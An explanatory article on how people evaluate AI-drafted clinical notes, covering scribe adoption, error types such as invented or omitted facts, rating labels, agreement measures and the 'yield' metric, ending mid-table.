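# Human evaluation of AI-generated clinical notes: error categories, yield and post-editing

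## What is an AI-drafted clinical note, and why do people rate it?

An AI-drafted clinical note is a record of a medical consultation that software writes from a recording of the conversation. The software is usually called an AI scribe, but it is also known as an "ambient scribe" or "ambient voice technology". The clinician who saw the patient corrects and signs the draft, which then becomes part of the patient's record.

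Doctors have reason to want AI-drafted notes because filling in electronic records can take as much time as attending to patients, as Krishna, Khosla and colleagues observed in *Generating SOAP Notes from Doctor-Patient Conversations Using Modular Summarization Techniques* (2020). They built the first system that drafted a whole note from a doctor's conversation with a patient.

Commercial products have since spread quickly, although estimates of how far vary widely. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 28% of physicians in the United States used AI for billing codes, medical charts or visit notes in early 2026, up from 21% in 2024. That category includes more than scribes. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that 62.6% of American hospitals that use records software from Epic, the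 country's largest supplier, had adopted a scribe or were installing one by June 2025. The study counted a hospital as soon as its parent health system had a tool, so the figure measures availability more than daily use.

British surveys disagree more sharply. Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, found that 40% of 598 general practitioners (GPs) were using a scribe in September and October 2025, on average in 60% of their consultations. A month earlier, a survey of 1,003 GPs for *Ambient AI in primary care* had found that 14% were. Use probably didn't nearly triple in a month. More likely, the two surveys reached different kinds of doctor. The wording of the question also matters. In Australia, The Medical Republic's *How many GPs are actually using AI scribes?* (2026) reported that 18.7% of 1,535 GPs personally used a scribe when consulting.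 Six months earlier, a poll that asked GPs about use "in your general practice" had found 40%. A reasonable but rough guess for 2026 is that a fifth to two fifths of doctors in these countries use a scribe.

### One consultation, from recording to record

*For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of the technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, describes five steps. A microphone records the conversation. Speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript and marks who is speaking. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, turns the transcript into a draft note, sometimes using the patient's earlier records. The clinician reviews and approves the draft. The approved text then goes into the patient's record.

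The language model's step separates a scribe from dictation software. A transcript is supposed to contain everything, whereas a note contains what another clinician will need, in the order they expect. In the data Krishna and colleagues used, from 6,862 real visits, the average conversation lasted a little over nine minutes and contained about 1,500 words, while the average note had 320 words.

Notes in general practice usually follow the SOAP format, named after its four parts. *Subjective* covers what the patient reports, such as symptoms and medical history. *Objective* covers what the clinician observes or measures. *Assessment* is the clinician's judgement of the problem, typically a diagnosis, and *Plan* sets out the tests, drugs and follow-up.

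An invented consultation will show both the format and the ways in which a draft can go wrong. A 58-year-old woman tells her doctor that she has had a dry cough for three weeks, worse at night, and no fever. Five weeks ago she started ramipril, a drug for high blood pressure. She mentions that an earlier blood-pressure drug, amlodipine, made her ankles swell. The doctor reads out her blood pressure, 142 over 86, then listens to her chest and tells her that it is clear. Ramipril is a common cause of dry cough, so the doctor stops it, prescribes 50 mg of losartan once daily instead, and orders a blood test for two weeks' time to check her kidney function and potassium. Nobody mentions smoking. The scribe produces this draft:

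| No. | Part | Sentence in the draft | Checked against the consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Subjective | Dry cough for three weeks, worse at night. | Correct |
| 2 | Subjective | No fever. | Correct |
| 3 | Subjective | Started ramipril five weeks ago for high blood pressure. | Correct |
| 4 | Subjective | Cough is dry and troublesome at night. | Correct, but repeats sentence 1 |
| 5 | Subjective | Non-smoker. | Invented |
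| 6 | Objective | Blood pressure 142/86. | Correct |
| 7 | Objective | Chest clear. | Correct |
| 8 | Assessment | Cough probably due to ramipril. | Correct |
| 9 | Plan | Stop ramipril and start losartan 15 mg once daily. | Wrong dose: the doctor said 50 mg |
| 10 | Plan | Blood test for kidney function and potassium in two weeks. | Correct |

The draft also leaves out the swollen ankles. A doctor who relied on this note a year later might well prescribe amlodipine again.

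The wrong dose probably began in the transcript, since "fifty" and "fifteen" sound alike. Real transcripts contain many errors like this. *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022) includes one in which a patient with diarrhoea describes a loose and watery "stole". Readers can easily correct that error, but others look plausible. In a test on dictated orthodontic records reported by O'Kane and colleagues, one product changed an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day to a minimum of ten minutes. Speech recognition also tends to lose or garble the "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" that patients use to answer yes or no. Average accuracy is a poor guide to the danger of these errors, because a single wrong word can reverse a finding. The best commercial product in the orthodontic test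 got 5.4% of words wrong, slightly better than the usual rate of about 6% for professional human transcribers. Accuracy also falls when several people talk in a noisy room, and error rates are higher for Black patients than for white patients.

Nothing in the recording sounds like the invented "non-smoker", so the language model must have added it while writing the note. Krishna and colleagues saw their own system do the same. When it received conversation irrelevant to the section it was writing, it sometimes filled the gap with a stock phrase, for example that the patient did not smoke or had had a flu shot. It also inferred from a mention of digoxin, a heart drug, that the patient had a history of heart disease. That may be a fair guess, but nobody in the room had said it.

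Products now on sale make the same kinds of error as that older system, although current language models write far better prose. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes a test in which the province's purchasing agency gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals checked the resulting notes. Of the 20 AI scribes that won approval, nine invented information, such as a referral for therapy that was not in the recordings. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes. Two recordings are far too few to estimate any product's error rate. The test may also have been lenient, because vendors produced their notes offline and could have run the recordings more than once.

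A scribe that works from sound alone cannot record a patient's visible distress or body language (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025, *Beyond human ears*). It also cannot record an examination finding that the doctor does not say aloud. The clinician's review is the last chance to correct any of this before the note is signed and enters the record.

### Why software cannot simply mark the notes

The easy way to evaluate a draft is to compare it with a reference note, which a person has written for the same consultation. Developers usually use ROUGE, a family of measures borrowed from research on summarising ordinary text. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the draft and the reference share, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, even if other words come between them. A score of 100 means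 a complete match. Of the 18 studies of note-writing systems that Moramarco and colleagues found, 13 reported an automatic score, typically ROUGE, and 12 included a small evaluation by people.

ROUGE-1 can score a wrong sentence above a correct one. Suppose the reference for sentence 9 of the invented note reads "Stop ramipril and start losartan 50 mg once daily". The draft's sentence has the wrong dose but shares eight of the nine words, so it scores 89. A second draft might read "Switch from ramipril to losartan, 50 mg every day", which is correct but shares only four of the nine words and scores 44.

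Krishna and colleagues ran into the same problem on a larger scale when they compared their system with two crude baselines. One ignored the conversation and used a random note from the training data, nearly always about a different patient. The other copied the lines of conversation that human annotators had marked as evidence for the reference note. The random note read like a SOAP note but had the wrong contents, and it still scored slightly higher on ROUGE-1 (34.99 versus 33.07) than the evidence, which had the right contents in conversational form.

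ROUGE can still help a developer choose between similar systems trained on the same notes, although it doesn't measure whether a dose is right. The best system in that study scored 57.51, well above both baselines, and the three systems that people also rated came out in the same order on ROUGE as in the human ratings.

Checking a draft for overlap with the transcript would not solve the problem either, because good notes mostly reword what people say. In the human-written notes that Krishna and colleagues used, about 85% of three-word sequences did not appear in the conversation.

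A deeper difficulty is that a reference note is one clinician's version of events, and it is sometimes mistaken. Moramarco and colleagues staged 57 mock consultations and had five GPs check notes against the recordings, including notes written by the consulting doctors. The GPs found an average of 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions in each of the doctors' notes. One doctor wrote that the patient's wife and children were all vomiting, when the patient had mentioned only one child who had vomited. In another note, the GPs marked as wrong several statements in which the doctor had inferred conditions the patient never named, but a senior clinician then judged those statements acceptable. Moramarco and colleagues concluded that it is unclear whether a consultation has a single correct note. A draft may therefore differ from the reference because it is wrong, because it is worded differently,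 or because it is better.

### What a rater can judge

So researchers use raters, people who judge notes under written instructions. Some raters are practising doctors, like the five GPs, while others are workers trained in writing SOAP notes, like those Krishna and colleagues used.

A rater can judge whether each sentence in the draft is true, understandable and worth including. The number of sentences that meet all three criteria is the draft's yield, a rough guide to how much editing it needs. A rater can also score the whole note, for instance from 1 to 5 for how comprehensive it is, or check the consultation for facts that the draft should contain but does not.

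Looking for missing facts is different from checking sentences. Moramarco and colleagues had their GPs list "incorrect statements", sentences with at least one factual error when compared with the recording, separately from "omissions", medical facts that belonged in the note but were absent. A rater who reads "Non-smoker" can check it in a minute by searching the transcript for any mention of smoking. But the draft doesn't mention the swollen ankles, so someone who reads only the draft won't notice that they are missing. O'Kane and colleagues similarly point out that clinicians who review drafts have to recognise what is absent, which may be harder than correcting what is present.

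To identify errors of omission, raters also have to decide what belonged in the note. Human-written records leave out a lot. Topaz and colleagues report that in home nursing, about half of the patient problems that came up in conversation never reached the electronic record, in some cases because they were not severe enough to need writing down. An omission is therefore not always an error, and raters who take thorough notes will count more omissions as errors than raters who take brief ones.

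This is why studies report agreement, a measure of how closely different raters' judgements of the same notes match. A simple percentage can make raters look more consistent than they are. If two people each check 100 sentences and reject five at random without reading them, they will still agree on about 90, because both accept nearly everything. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It divides the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected from chance and subtracts the result from 1, so perfect agreement gives 1 and guesswork gives about 0. If the same two people read the sentences properly, still rejected five each and agreed on 96 of the 100, alpha would be only about 0.58. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, put the lowest acceptable value at 0.667.

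Alpha also works for counts and rankings. Moramarco and colleagues give the example of one rater who needs 60 seconds to correct a first note and 120 to correct a second, while another needs 180 and 240. Both raters corrected the first note faster, so if alpha is calculated from the order alone, their agreement is perfect. A low alpha doesn't necessarily mean that the raters were careless. Moramarco and colleagues attributed their own raters' disagreements partly to mistakes in a difficult task and partly to style, since some doctors write down nearly everything and others only the most important facts.

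## What do raters decide about each sentence?

In a study presented at a conference in August 2021, Krishna and colleagues had raters answer five questions about every sentence in a draft. Later studies have kept some of the resulting labels and replaced others.

In the test, three systems each drafted a note for every one of 45 real conversations, producing 135 notes and 3,501 sentences. One system wrote the whole note in a single pass over the transcript. The other two picked out the lines relevant to each section, grouped nearby lines, and wrote one sentence per group. These two differed only in the language model that wrote the sentences. All three systems divided the note more finely than the four SOAP parts, into as many as 15 sections such as Past Medical History, Medications and Immunizations.

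Raters worked on a web page that showed the conversation and the three notes. The notes came in random order, so that raters wouldn't know which system had written which. A search box helped raters find the relevant part of the conversation, although it could only find words. A search for "smoke" will miss a patient who says she gave up cigarettes. For each sentence, raters then answered these questions:

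1. Is it factually correct?
2. Does it simply repeat something the note has already mentioned?
3. Is it clinically irrelevant?
4. Is it incoherent, meaning that errors of grammar or sense make it impossible to understand?
5. Is its topic wrong for the section it appears in?

Finally, the raters gave the whole note two scores from 1 to 5, one for how comprehensive it was and one for how much it copied the conversation word for word. The comprehensiveness score is the protocol's only check for missing facts.

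### Who the raters were

The raters had backgrounds in clinical transcription, billing and similar documentation work, and were not necessarily professional medical scribes. They had also helped write the notes that the systems were trained on. Abridge, which now sells an AI scribe, created the dataset of notes and supplied the raters.

These raters knew the format thoroughly, which helps in spotting a misfiled or repeated sentence. They were less able to judge whether a detail is clinically irrelevant, or whether a diagnosis can be inferred from a drug.

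The raters may also have shared the note-writing habits reflected in the notes they were judging. In a sample visit that Krishna and colleagues published, the doctor mentions metformin as a future option but proposes a different drug "instead of using Metformin this time". The system's draft lists metformin once a day under prescriptions, which looks like an error, but the human-written note for the same visit also lists metformin there. A rater who had learned to write notes that way might not have marked the draft's version as wrong. The example is not conclusive, because the researchers changed drug names and other details to protect the patient's privacy.

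### What the labels mean

Krishna and colleagues published total counts for each label but not how raters labeled individual sentences. Based on their definitions, output from their systems would fall under the labels roughly as follows. The counts are totals across the three systems.

| Label | Example | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive | "followup in 8 weeks", in two sections of the same note | 370 |
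| Incoherent | "patient is on leg", under Medications | 378 |
| True | "amlodipine half a pill a day", as the doctor had instructed | 2,366 |
| False | "xarelto", a blood thinner, drawn from an exchange about an old leg fracture | 341 |
| Truth undecided | No published example | 46 |
| Clinically irrelevant | No published example; a remark about parking would qualify | 83 |
| Wrong section | "patient is on digoxin", under Past Medical History | 137 |

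The first five counts add up to exactly 3,501, the total number of sentences. They also add up to the total for each of the three systems, and for all three sets of summaries in a parallel test on business meetings. If raters had answered every question independently, the sums would very likely exceed the totals, because a sentence that repeats a true statement is normally true as well and would be counted in two rows.

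The likely explanation is that raters' answers about truth counted only for sentences that had already passed the checks for repetition and incoherence. Krishna and colleagues don't describe such a step, so it is unclear whether the web page skipped the truth question for the other sentences or the researchers sorted the answers afterwards.

The 341 false sentences make up 9.7% of all sentences, but 12.4% of the 2,753 that were neither repetitive nor incoherent. The true number may be higher than 341, because if a draft gave the wrong dose twice, raters would probably label the second mention repetitive and not false.

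The first five rows account for every sentence, so a sentence with either of the last two labels, irrelevant or misfiled, must also appear in one of those rows. A true sentence in the wrong section still counts towards the draft's yield.

Each label also applies to a whole sentence. Sentence 9 of the invented note in the previous section reads "Stop ramipril and start losartan 15 mg once daily". The instruction to stop ramipril and the choice of losartan are correct, but the dose is wrong, so the rater has to label all of it false. If the system had written the two instructions as separate sentences, the first would have been true.

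### Sentences that are hard to label

In an exchange reported by Krishna and colleagues, a patient with a fractured leg said that the feeling never goes away completely after a break like that. From this exchange, one of the language models wrote under Immunizations that the patient had had a flu shot. The sentence is grammatical, not redundant and in the right section, but nothing in the exchange supports it. Nothing contradicts it either, and many patients have had a flu shot, so it could be true. A rater could reject it for lack of evidence or leave its truth undecided. Raters left only 46 sentences undecided, so they probably called most unsupported statements false. That seems right for a medical record, since a doctor who reads that a patient has had a flu shot may not offer one.

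Inferences are harder to judge. In the digoxin case, the doctor asked whether the patient was on the drug and the patient murmured agreement. One model recorded this as "history of heart disease". A model also inferred high cholesterol from pravastatin, which is a riskier guess because doctors also prescribe that drug to prevent heart attacks in people whose cholesterol is not especially high. In a third case, a doctor explained that a patient had leaky heart valves, and a model turned the explanation into an instruction by adding "check valves" to the section for tests and appointments. Krishna and colleagues discuss all three as inferences and count the third as an error, but they published no rule telling raters which inferences to count as errors.

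The digoxin exchange also shows that the labels for repetition and wrong section can conflict. Given the same lines, the other model wrote "patient is on digoxin" under Past Medical History and "digoxin" under Medications, where the drug belongs. Past Medical History comes first in these notes, so if both sentences appeared in one draft, a rater who followed the second question literally would mark the one under Medications as the repeat, and only the misfiled sentence would count towards yield.

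Whether a sentence is true sometimes depends on which section of the note it appears in. In another exchange, the doctor told a patient taking amlodipine for high blood pressure that their blood pressure was now a bit low, and halved the dose. One model wrote "low blood pressure" under Past Medical History, which is true of the patient today but nearly the opposite of their history. A rater could reasonably choose "false" or "wrong section", but only "false" would lower the yield.

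The five questions do not cover contradictions between sentences. One doctor asked about chest pain twice, first about the present and later about the moments before a past fall. The draft recorded that the patient denied chest pain and also that the patient confirmed it, without saying which time each answer referred to. The conversation supports each sentence, so a rater who checks them one at a time could pass both, but a doctor who reads the note will not know what to believe. The error occurred because the system summarised each group of lines separately, without checking the result against the rest of the note.

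### What doctors complained about when they could write freely

Krishna and colleagues chose their labels in advance. Moramarco and colleagues instead derived error types by sorting doctors' comments about AI-generated notes. Their five GPs listed incorrect statements and omissions, and had a box called "Other issues" for anything else they noticed. The most common types are below, with the nearest label from the earlier protocol.

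| Error type | Comments | Example | Nearest label in Krishna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 93 | "loose and watery stools", then "stool is mainly watery" | Repetitive |
| Omission | 57 | No mention that the patient was unable to open their bowels | None for sentences; the comprehensiveness score |
| Incorrect order of statements | 38 | "Social smoker" recorded in the alcohol section | Wrong section, in part |
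| Incorrect statement | 34 | The brother has diabetes, when it was the mother | False |
| Contradiction | 25 | No family history of bowel issues, but the father had colon cancer | None |
| Symptom mentioned, reported as fact | 18 | Tingling hands, which only the doctor had mentioned | False or undecided |
| Hallucination | 17 | The patient was "at home and in a private place" | False |

The comments are useful for finding out what kinds of problem exist, but not for estimating how often they occur. The GPs commented on repetition nearly three times as often as on factual error, but they had been instructed not to log repeated text as an incorrect statement or an omission, so the comments box was the natural place to report it. Factual errors had their own table, where the GPs entered an average of 3.9 per generated note. Five GPs each read 228 generated notes, so they made roughly 4,400 entries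 in the table, compared with 34 comments.

The kinds of error listed mostly support the earlier labels. They include repetition, false statements, misplaced material and nonsensical sentences, such as "No recent unwell with diarrhoea". The important additions are omission and contradiction.

The GPs also made distinctions that a true-or-false question doesn't capture. They used "hallucination" for material that nobody had mentioned and "incorrect statement" for details the system had got wrong, such as which relative was ill. Another nine comments were about statements that were misleading but not exactly false. One note described a patient who had been off sick for a few days as "not working", which reads as though the patient were unemployed. A rater answering the five questions might well mark that sentence true.

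Moramarco and colleagues traced repetition, disjointed notes and contradiction to their models' tendency to follow the order of the conversation. Patients don't talk in the order of a SOAP note. They may mention a symptom at the start, return to it ten minutes later and correct themselves after the doctor has discussed the plan. A system that records things in the order they come up will repeat itself and sometimes contradict itself.

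### How later studies changed the labels

Ramprasad, Ferracane and Selvaraj (2023), in *Generating more faithful and consistent SOAP notes using attribute-specific parameters*, worked with similar data from Abridge, where two of them were employed. But they didn't reuse the five questions. Their rater judged short summaries of single exchanges, each written for one section of a note. There were 60 exchanges, each with a human-written summary for reference and summaries from two systems in random order. For each system's summary, the rater answered three questions:

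- Is it relevant to its section?
- Is it accurate, compared with the exchange and the human-written summary?
- Is it missing information that the human-written summary contains?

The newer protocol kept accuracy from the earlier one. Relevance to the section roughly combined two of the old labels, clinical irrelevance and wrong section. The protocol also added a question about missing information and dropped the questions about repetition and incoherence. Dropping repetition made sense because a rater who sees one short summary at a time can't tell whether the rest of the note already contains the same fact. Raters also answered on a graded scale, so a major inaccuracy counted as "weak" accuracy instead of simply false.

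The rater found both systems' summaries highly relevant but judged the new system's more accurate and more complete. This evidence is thin because it comes from one medical expert. The researchers hired the expert through the freelancing site Upwork, paid $50 an hour for three to four hours of work, and could not afford a second rater.

Showing raters a human-written reference summary makes missing facts much easier to find, but it also encourages them to trust that summary. In one published example, a doctor asks about a patient's breathing and the patient answers that it has been great, even with a cold. The reference, under Past Medical History, reads "Patient had shortness of breath". The new system wrote "Patient had breathing problem", which Ramprasad and colleagues present as an improvement over a rival's "Breathing has been doing great". The writer of the reference may have reasonably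 inferred that the doctor asked because of an earlier problem, but the exchange alone doesn't establish that. A rater who sees the reference would probably accept the new system's version, while one who sees only the exchange might reject it.

Abridge later replaced the choice between true and false with a scale. Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* sets out five levels of support for each claim in a note:

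- *directly supported*: the transcript states it explicitly;
- *reasonable inference*: most clinicians would confidently infer it from the transcript alone;
- *questionable inference*: it is plausible, but so are other readings;
- *unmentioned*: nothing in the transcript states or implies it;
- *contradiction*: it conflicts with the transcript.

Claims without direct support also get one of three severity grades, based on the harm they could do if left uncorrected. Abridge's example of a reasonable inference is a note that refers to diabetes after a conversation about metformin and HbA1c, a blood-sugar test. Heart disease inferred from digoxin would probably get the same label. High cholesterol inferred from pravastatin looks more like a questionable inference, and the flu shot counts as "unmentioned". The chest-pain case still doesn't fit any of the labels, because "contradiction" on this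 scale means a conflict with the transcript, and the transcript supported both sentences in that case.

Other companies classify inferences differently. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026), from the scribe company Augnito, treats any medically reasonable inference as supported. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues, 2026), from the scribe company Suki, lists inference as one of four types of hallucination, alongside fabrication, transformation and misattribution, although its raters could also mark a sentence as benign. The same sentence about heart disease could therefore count as supported in the first study and as a hallucination in the second.

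In other respects, Gupta and colleagues stayed fairly close to the 2021 labels, though they dropped clinical irrelevance. Three clinicians divided up 40 human-written notes from a public collection and marked each sentence for hallucination, misplacement, redundancy and flow. They also checked the notes against a separate list of 2,062 facts that an AI system had extracted from the conversations, and marked the facts that were missing. This allowed omissions to be counted by fact, which a sentence-by-sentence check cannot do.

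Misplacement matters to users more than its small count in 2021 suggests. It accounted for at least 10% of complaints in a year of feedback from 480 dissatisfied users of Suki's product, with each user given equal weight. It is also hard to define. When Gupta and colleagues gave an AI judge only the complaint that content was in the wrong section, it flagged 28 of the 40 human-written notes. Half of the sentences it flagged were of kinds that the researchers' own rules allow in those sections, such as family and social history. Krishna and colleagues' fifth question is about as broad, and a human rater without further rules might also rely on a personal idea of a tidy note.

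Gupta and colleagues addressed this by asking about one pair of sections at a time, for example whether a sentence in the history contains a plan or a definitive diagnosis. The history may include the patient's own account of symptoms, but not a diagnosis. They also limited redundancy to repetition within a section, because reviewers judged repetition across sections inconsistently. Under that rule, neither of the two digoxin sentences would count as a repeat, and the rater would only have to decide whether the first was in the wrong section.

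More specific labels help developers see what to fix. Abridge now sorts user feedback into more than 50 error categories. But a list that suits engineers may be too long for a person reading a note. Moramarco and colleagues describe an earlier study in which three experts scored 40 generated notes on 30 criteria each and found the scale too difficult and detailed to use.

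## How is yield calculated, and what makes it rise?

Yield turns the labels on individual sentences into a single number for the draft. Krishna and colleagues defined it as the fraction of a draft's sentences that an editor would keep. The editor keeps a sentence only if it is factually correct and raters have not marked it as repetitive or incoherent:

yield = sentences kept ÷ all sentences in the draft

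The invented note about the patient with a dry cough has ten sentences. One repeats an earlier sentence, one is made up and one gives the wrong dose, so the editor keeps seven and the yield is 70%.

The editor also deletes sentences whose truth the raters could not decide, because these don't count as correct. Clinically irrelevant sentences and sentences in the wrong section stay if they pass the other checks. A misplaced sentence contains something worth moving, but the reason for keeping an irrelevant one is less clear, and Krishna and colleagues don't explain the choice.

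### An editor who only deletes

The definition assumes an imaginary editor who corrects each draft only by deleting bad sentences, never by rewriting, moving or adding anything. This is convenient because yield can then be calculated from the labels alone. But in the cough note, deleting the sentence with the wrong dose also removes the only instructions to stop ramipril and start losartan, leaving just a blood test in the plan. A real doctor would change "15" to "50" instead, and might also add the swollen ankles that the draft left out.

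Clinicians do much more than delete text when they edit AI drafts. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared drafts from two commercial scribes with the text that clinicians filed, across 62,811 note sections from outpatient clinics in California. The clinicians deleted 216,199 sentences, replaced 52,542 and inserted 165,939, so deletions made up about half of the changes. That share is probably too high, because the matching software counted a heavily rewritten sentence as one deletion plus one insertion.

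A word-by-word comparison avoids most of this problem. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,804 edits in 200 notes from the same health system, of which 855 were replacements, 556 were insertions and only 393 were deletions. Some edits also draw on information that the AI system never had. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) estimates that more than 45% of notes contain at least one such edit.

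Yield is therefore a poor estimate of how much work a particular draft will take. It also leaves out the time a clinician spends checking sentences that turn out to be fine, which only timed correction can measure. The assumption that editors only delete matters less when comparing systems. If two drafts are equally long and contain the same mix of faults, the one with fewer faulty sentences should take less work to correct, whatever method the editor uses.

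A subtler problem is that yield depends on how the note is divided into sentences. If the scribe had written "Stop ramipril" and "Start losartan 15 mg once daily" as two sentences, the note would contain the same words and the same error, but the editor would keep eight of 11 sentences, and the yield would rise from 70% to 73%.

Long sentences can have the opposite effect. In the sample note that Krishna and colleagues published from their best system, a sentence about the patient's haemoglobin repeats "it was really low" dozens of times. That sentence fills most of the note, yet it counts as one bad sentence, just as a stray "follow-up" would.

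A system can also raise its yield by writing less. A draft containing only "Dry cough for three weeks, worse at night" would score 100%.

### The scores of the three systems

The systems that Krishna and colleagues tested date from 2021 or earlier, and the language models in current scribes are far more capable. They were:

- *Conv2Note*, the baseline, which wrote the whole note in one pass. It used a pointer-generator, a kind of neural network that See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, developed for summarising news. A pointer-generator can copy words from the source text as well as produce new ones.
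- *Cluster2Sent with a pointer-generator*, which wrote one sentence for each group of relevant lines.
- *Cluster2Sent with T5*, which worked the same way but used T5, a language model that Google had already trained on a large amount of general text, to write the sentences.

The average yields were 62.0% for the baseline, 69.0% for Cluster2Sent with a pointer-generator and 74.7% for Cluster2Sent with T5. Krishna and colleagues report p < 0.02 for the advantage of both Cluster2Sent versions over the baseline, meaning that if the systems were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large less than one time in fifty. They also describe T5's advantage over the pointer-generator as significant, but give no p-value for it.

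The paper doesn't name the statistical test either, which matters because sentences from the same draft tend to share faults. A test that treated all 3,501 sentences as independent would exaggerate the strength of the evidence, a problem that comparing yields across the 45 conversations would avoid.

The published label counts show what produced these averages. Except in the first row, the percentages in the table below are new calculations from those counts, not results that Krishna and colleagues reported.

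| | Baseline | Cluster2Sent, pointer-generator | Cluster2Sent, T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average yield, as published | 62.0% | 69.0% | 74.7% |
| Pooled yield | 61.4% (587 of 956) | 66.9% (848 of 1,268) | 72.9% (931 of 1,277) |
| Incoherent | 16.9% | 12.5% | 4.5% |
| Repetitive | 10.0% | 10.0% | 11.5% |
| False | 10.5% | 9.1% | 9.8% |
| Truth undecided | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.3% |

The pooled yield is the fraction of all of a system's sentences that the editor would keep. The published figure is presumably an average over notes, so a short draft counts as much as a long one. Suppose the editor keeps 9 of 10 sentences in one draft and 18 of 30 in another. The average of the two yields is 75%, but the pooled yield is 27 out of 40, or 67.5%.

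The average yield is higher than the pooled yield for all three systems. If the published figures are averages over notes, longer drafts must have tended to have lower yields. Both methods are valid, but the average describes a typical draft and the pooled figure describes a typical sentence. Krishna and colleagues published the counts as totals, so only pooled figures can be broken down by label.

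### Most of the gain came from fluency

Pooled yield was 11.5 percentage points higher for Cluster2Sent with T5 than for the baseline. The share of incoherent sentences was 12.4 points lower, which is slightly more than the whole gain in yield. The share of false sentences was only 0.7 points lower, and the share of repetitive sentences was 1.5 points higher, which offset part of the gain.

The same thing shows up if yield is split into two factors. One is the share of sentences that are readable and not repeated. The other is the share of those sentences that are true. Multiplied together, they give the pooled yield:

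| | Readable and not repeated | True, out of those | Pooled yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73.0% | 84.1% | 61.4% |
| Cluster2Sent, pointer-generator | 77.5% | 86.3% | 66.9% |
| Cluster2Sent, T5 | 83.9% | 86.8% | 72.9% |

Replacing the pointer-generator with T5 raised the yield by six percentage points, but the share of readable, non-repeated sentences that were true rose by only half a point. False sentences increased from 9.1% to 9.8% of all sentences.

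This may partly be a side effect of better grammar. Raters' judgments of truth seem to have counted only for sentences that made sense, so as a model's writing improves, some sentences that would have been incoherent will be false instead. For example, given an exchange about an old leg fracture and asked to write something under Medications, the pointer-generator produced "patient is on leg", while T5 produced "xarelto", a blood thinner. The deleting editor removes one sentence in either case, but the T5 error is much worse for a doctor in a hurry, because a blood thinner looks normal in a list of drugs, while "patient is on leg" is obviously wrong.

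Krishna and colleagues suggest that T5 wrote fewer incoherent sentences because it had been trained on many well-formed ones before it was trained on medical conversations. This is plausible, and they have some indirect evidence. T5's ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap, was 66 with the general training and about 40 when they trained it from scratch on the medical data alone. Both versions worked from lines that human annotators had picked out and grouped, so the difference came from the writing step. But ROUGE doesn't directly measure coherence.

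The rest of the gain, about 5.5 points, came with the switch from writing the note in one pass to writing one sentence per group of lines. Again, most of the improvement was in coherence, although the share of false sentences also fell by 1.3 points. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grouping, because the pointer-generator in Cluster2Sent was also given the target section and the baseline wasn't.

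### Longer drafts and the number of errors

Because yield is a fraction, it doesn't reflect how long the draft is. The baseline wrote 21 sentences per note on average, and both versions of Cluster2Sent wrote 28. Dividing the label counts by the 45 conversations gives a different view of the same results:

| Sentences per draft | Baseline | Cluster2Sent, pointer-generator | Cluster2Sent, T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
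| Total | 21.2 | 28.2 | 28.4 |
| Kept | 13.0 | 18.8 | 20.7 |
| Deleted | 8.2 | 9.3 | 7.7 |
| False (included in deleted) | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

Cluster2Sent with a pointer-generator has a clearly higher yield than the baseline, but it leaves the editor about one more sentence to delete per note. If yield is meant to estimate editing work, it is not obvious which of the two should rank higher. T5 has the highest yield and leaves the fewest sentences to delete.

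T5 produced the most false statements. Its 45 drafts contained 125, compared with 100 in the baseline's, although false statements made up a slightly smaller share of T5's text. A doctor who signed the drafts without reading them would file a quarter more false statements with T5, the better system, than with the baseline.

That does not make the baseline safer overall, because it wrote less and so had fewer chances to make errors. Its drafts were about six sentences shorter than the human-written notes in the same dataset, which averaged 27.5 sentences. The researchers set the length of the Cluster2Sent drafts by adjusting how readily the system grouped lines until it produced about as many groups, and therefore sentences, as the human notes contained.

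In the evaluation by Moramarco and colleagues, longer notes also tended to contain more incorrect statements, with a correlation of a little over 0.5, where 1 would be perfect. Without note lengths, error counts therefore favour systems that write shorter notes, and error rates favour those that write longer ones.

A note can be 95% accurate and still contain several errors if it is long. Gupta and colleagues had clinicians and an AI judge check 40 human-written notes. After the researchers resolved every disagreement between the clinicians and the judge, 102 of 1,878 sentences (5.4%) counted as hallucinated. That is little more than half the share of T5's sentences that were false in 2021. But the human-written notes averaged 47 sentences, so each contained an average of about two and a half hallucinated sentences, nearly as many as the false ones in a T5 draft. The comparison doesn't show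 whether people or T5 wrote better notes, because the definitions differ, with Gupta and colleagues counting some inferences as hallucinations.

### Deleting irrelevant and misfiled sentences as well

A stricter editor would also delete sentences that are clinically irrelevant or in the wrong section. For *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians who used a scribe and were told that they trim low-value detail and move misplaced material. Both kinds of sentence create work, but moving a sentence, unlike deleting it, preserves the information.

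The 2021 counts don't allow an exact calculation of this stricter yield. Raters marked 24 of T5's sentences as irrelevant and 39 as misfiled, but Krishna and colleagues did not publish how many of those 63 the original editor would already have deleted for another reason. They do allow limits. If all 63 were otherwise acceptable and no sentence had both labels, the number kept falls from 931 to 868, and the yield from 72.9% to 68.0%. If all 63 were already among the deletions, nothing changes. The same calculation for the other systems gives:

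| | Lowest possible stricter yield | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52.9% | 61.4% |
| Cluster2Sent, pointer-generator | 60.9% | 66.9% |
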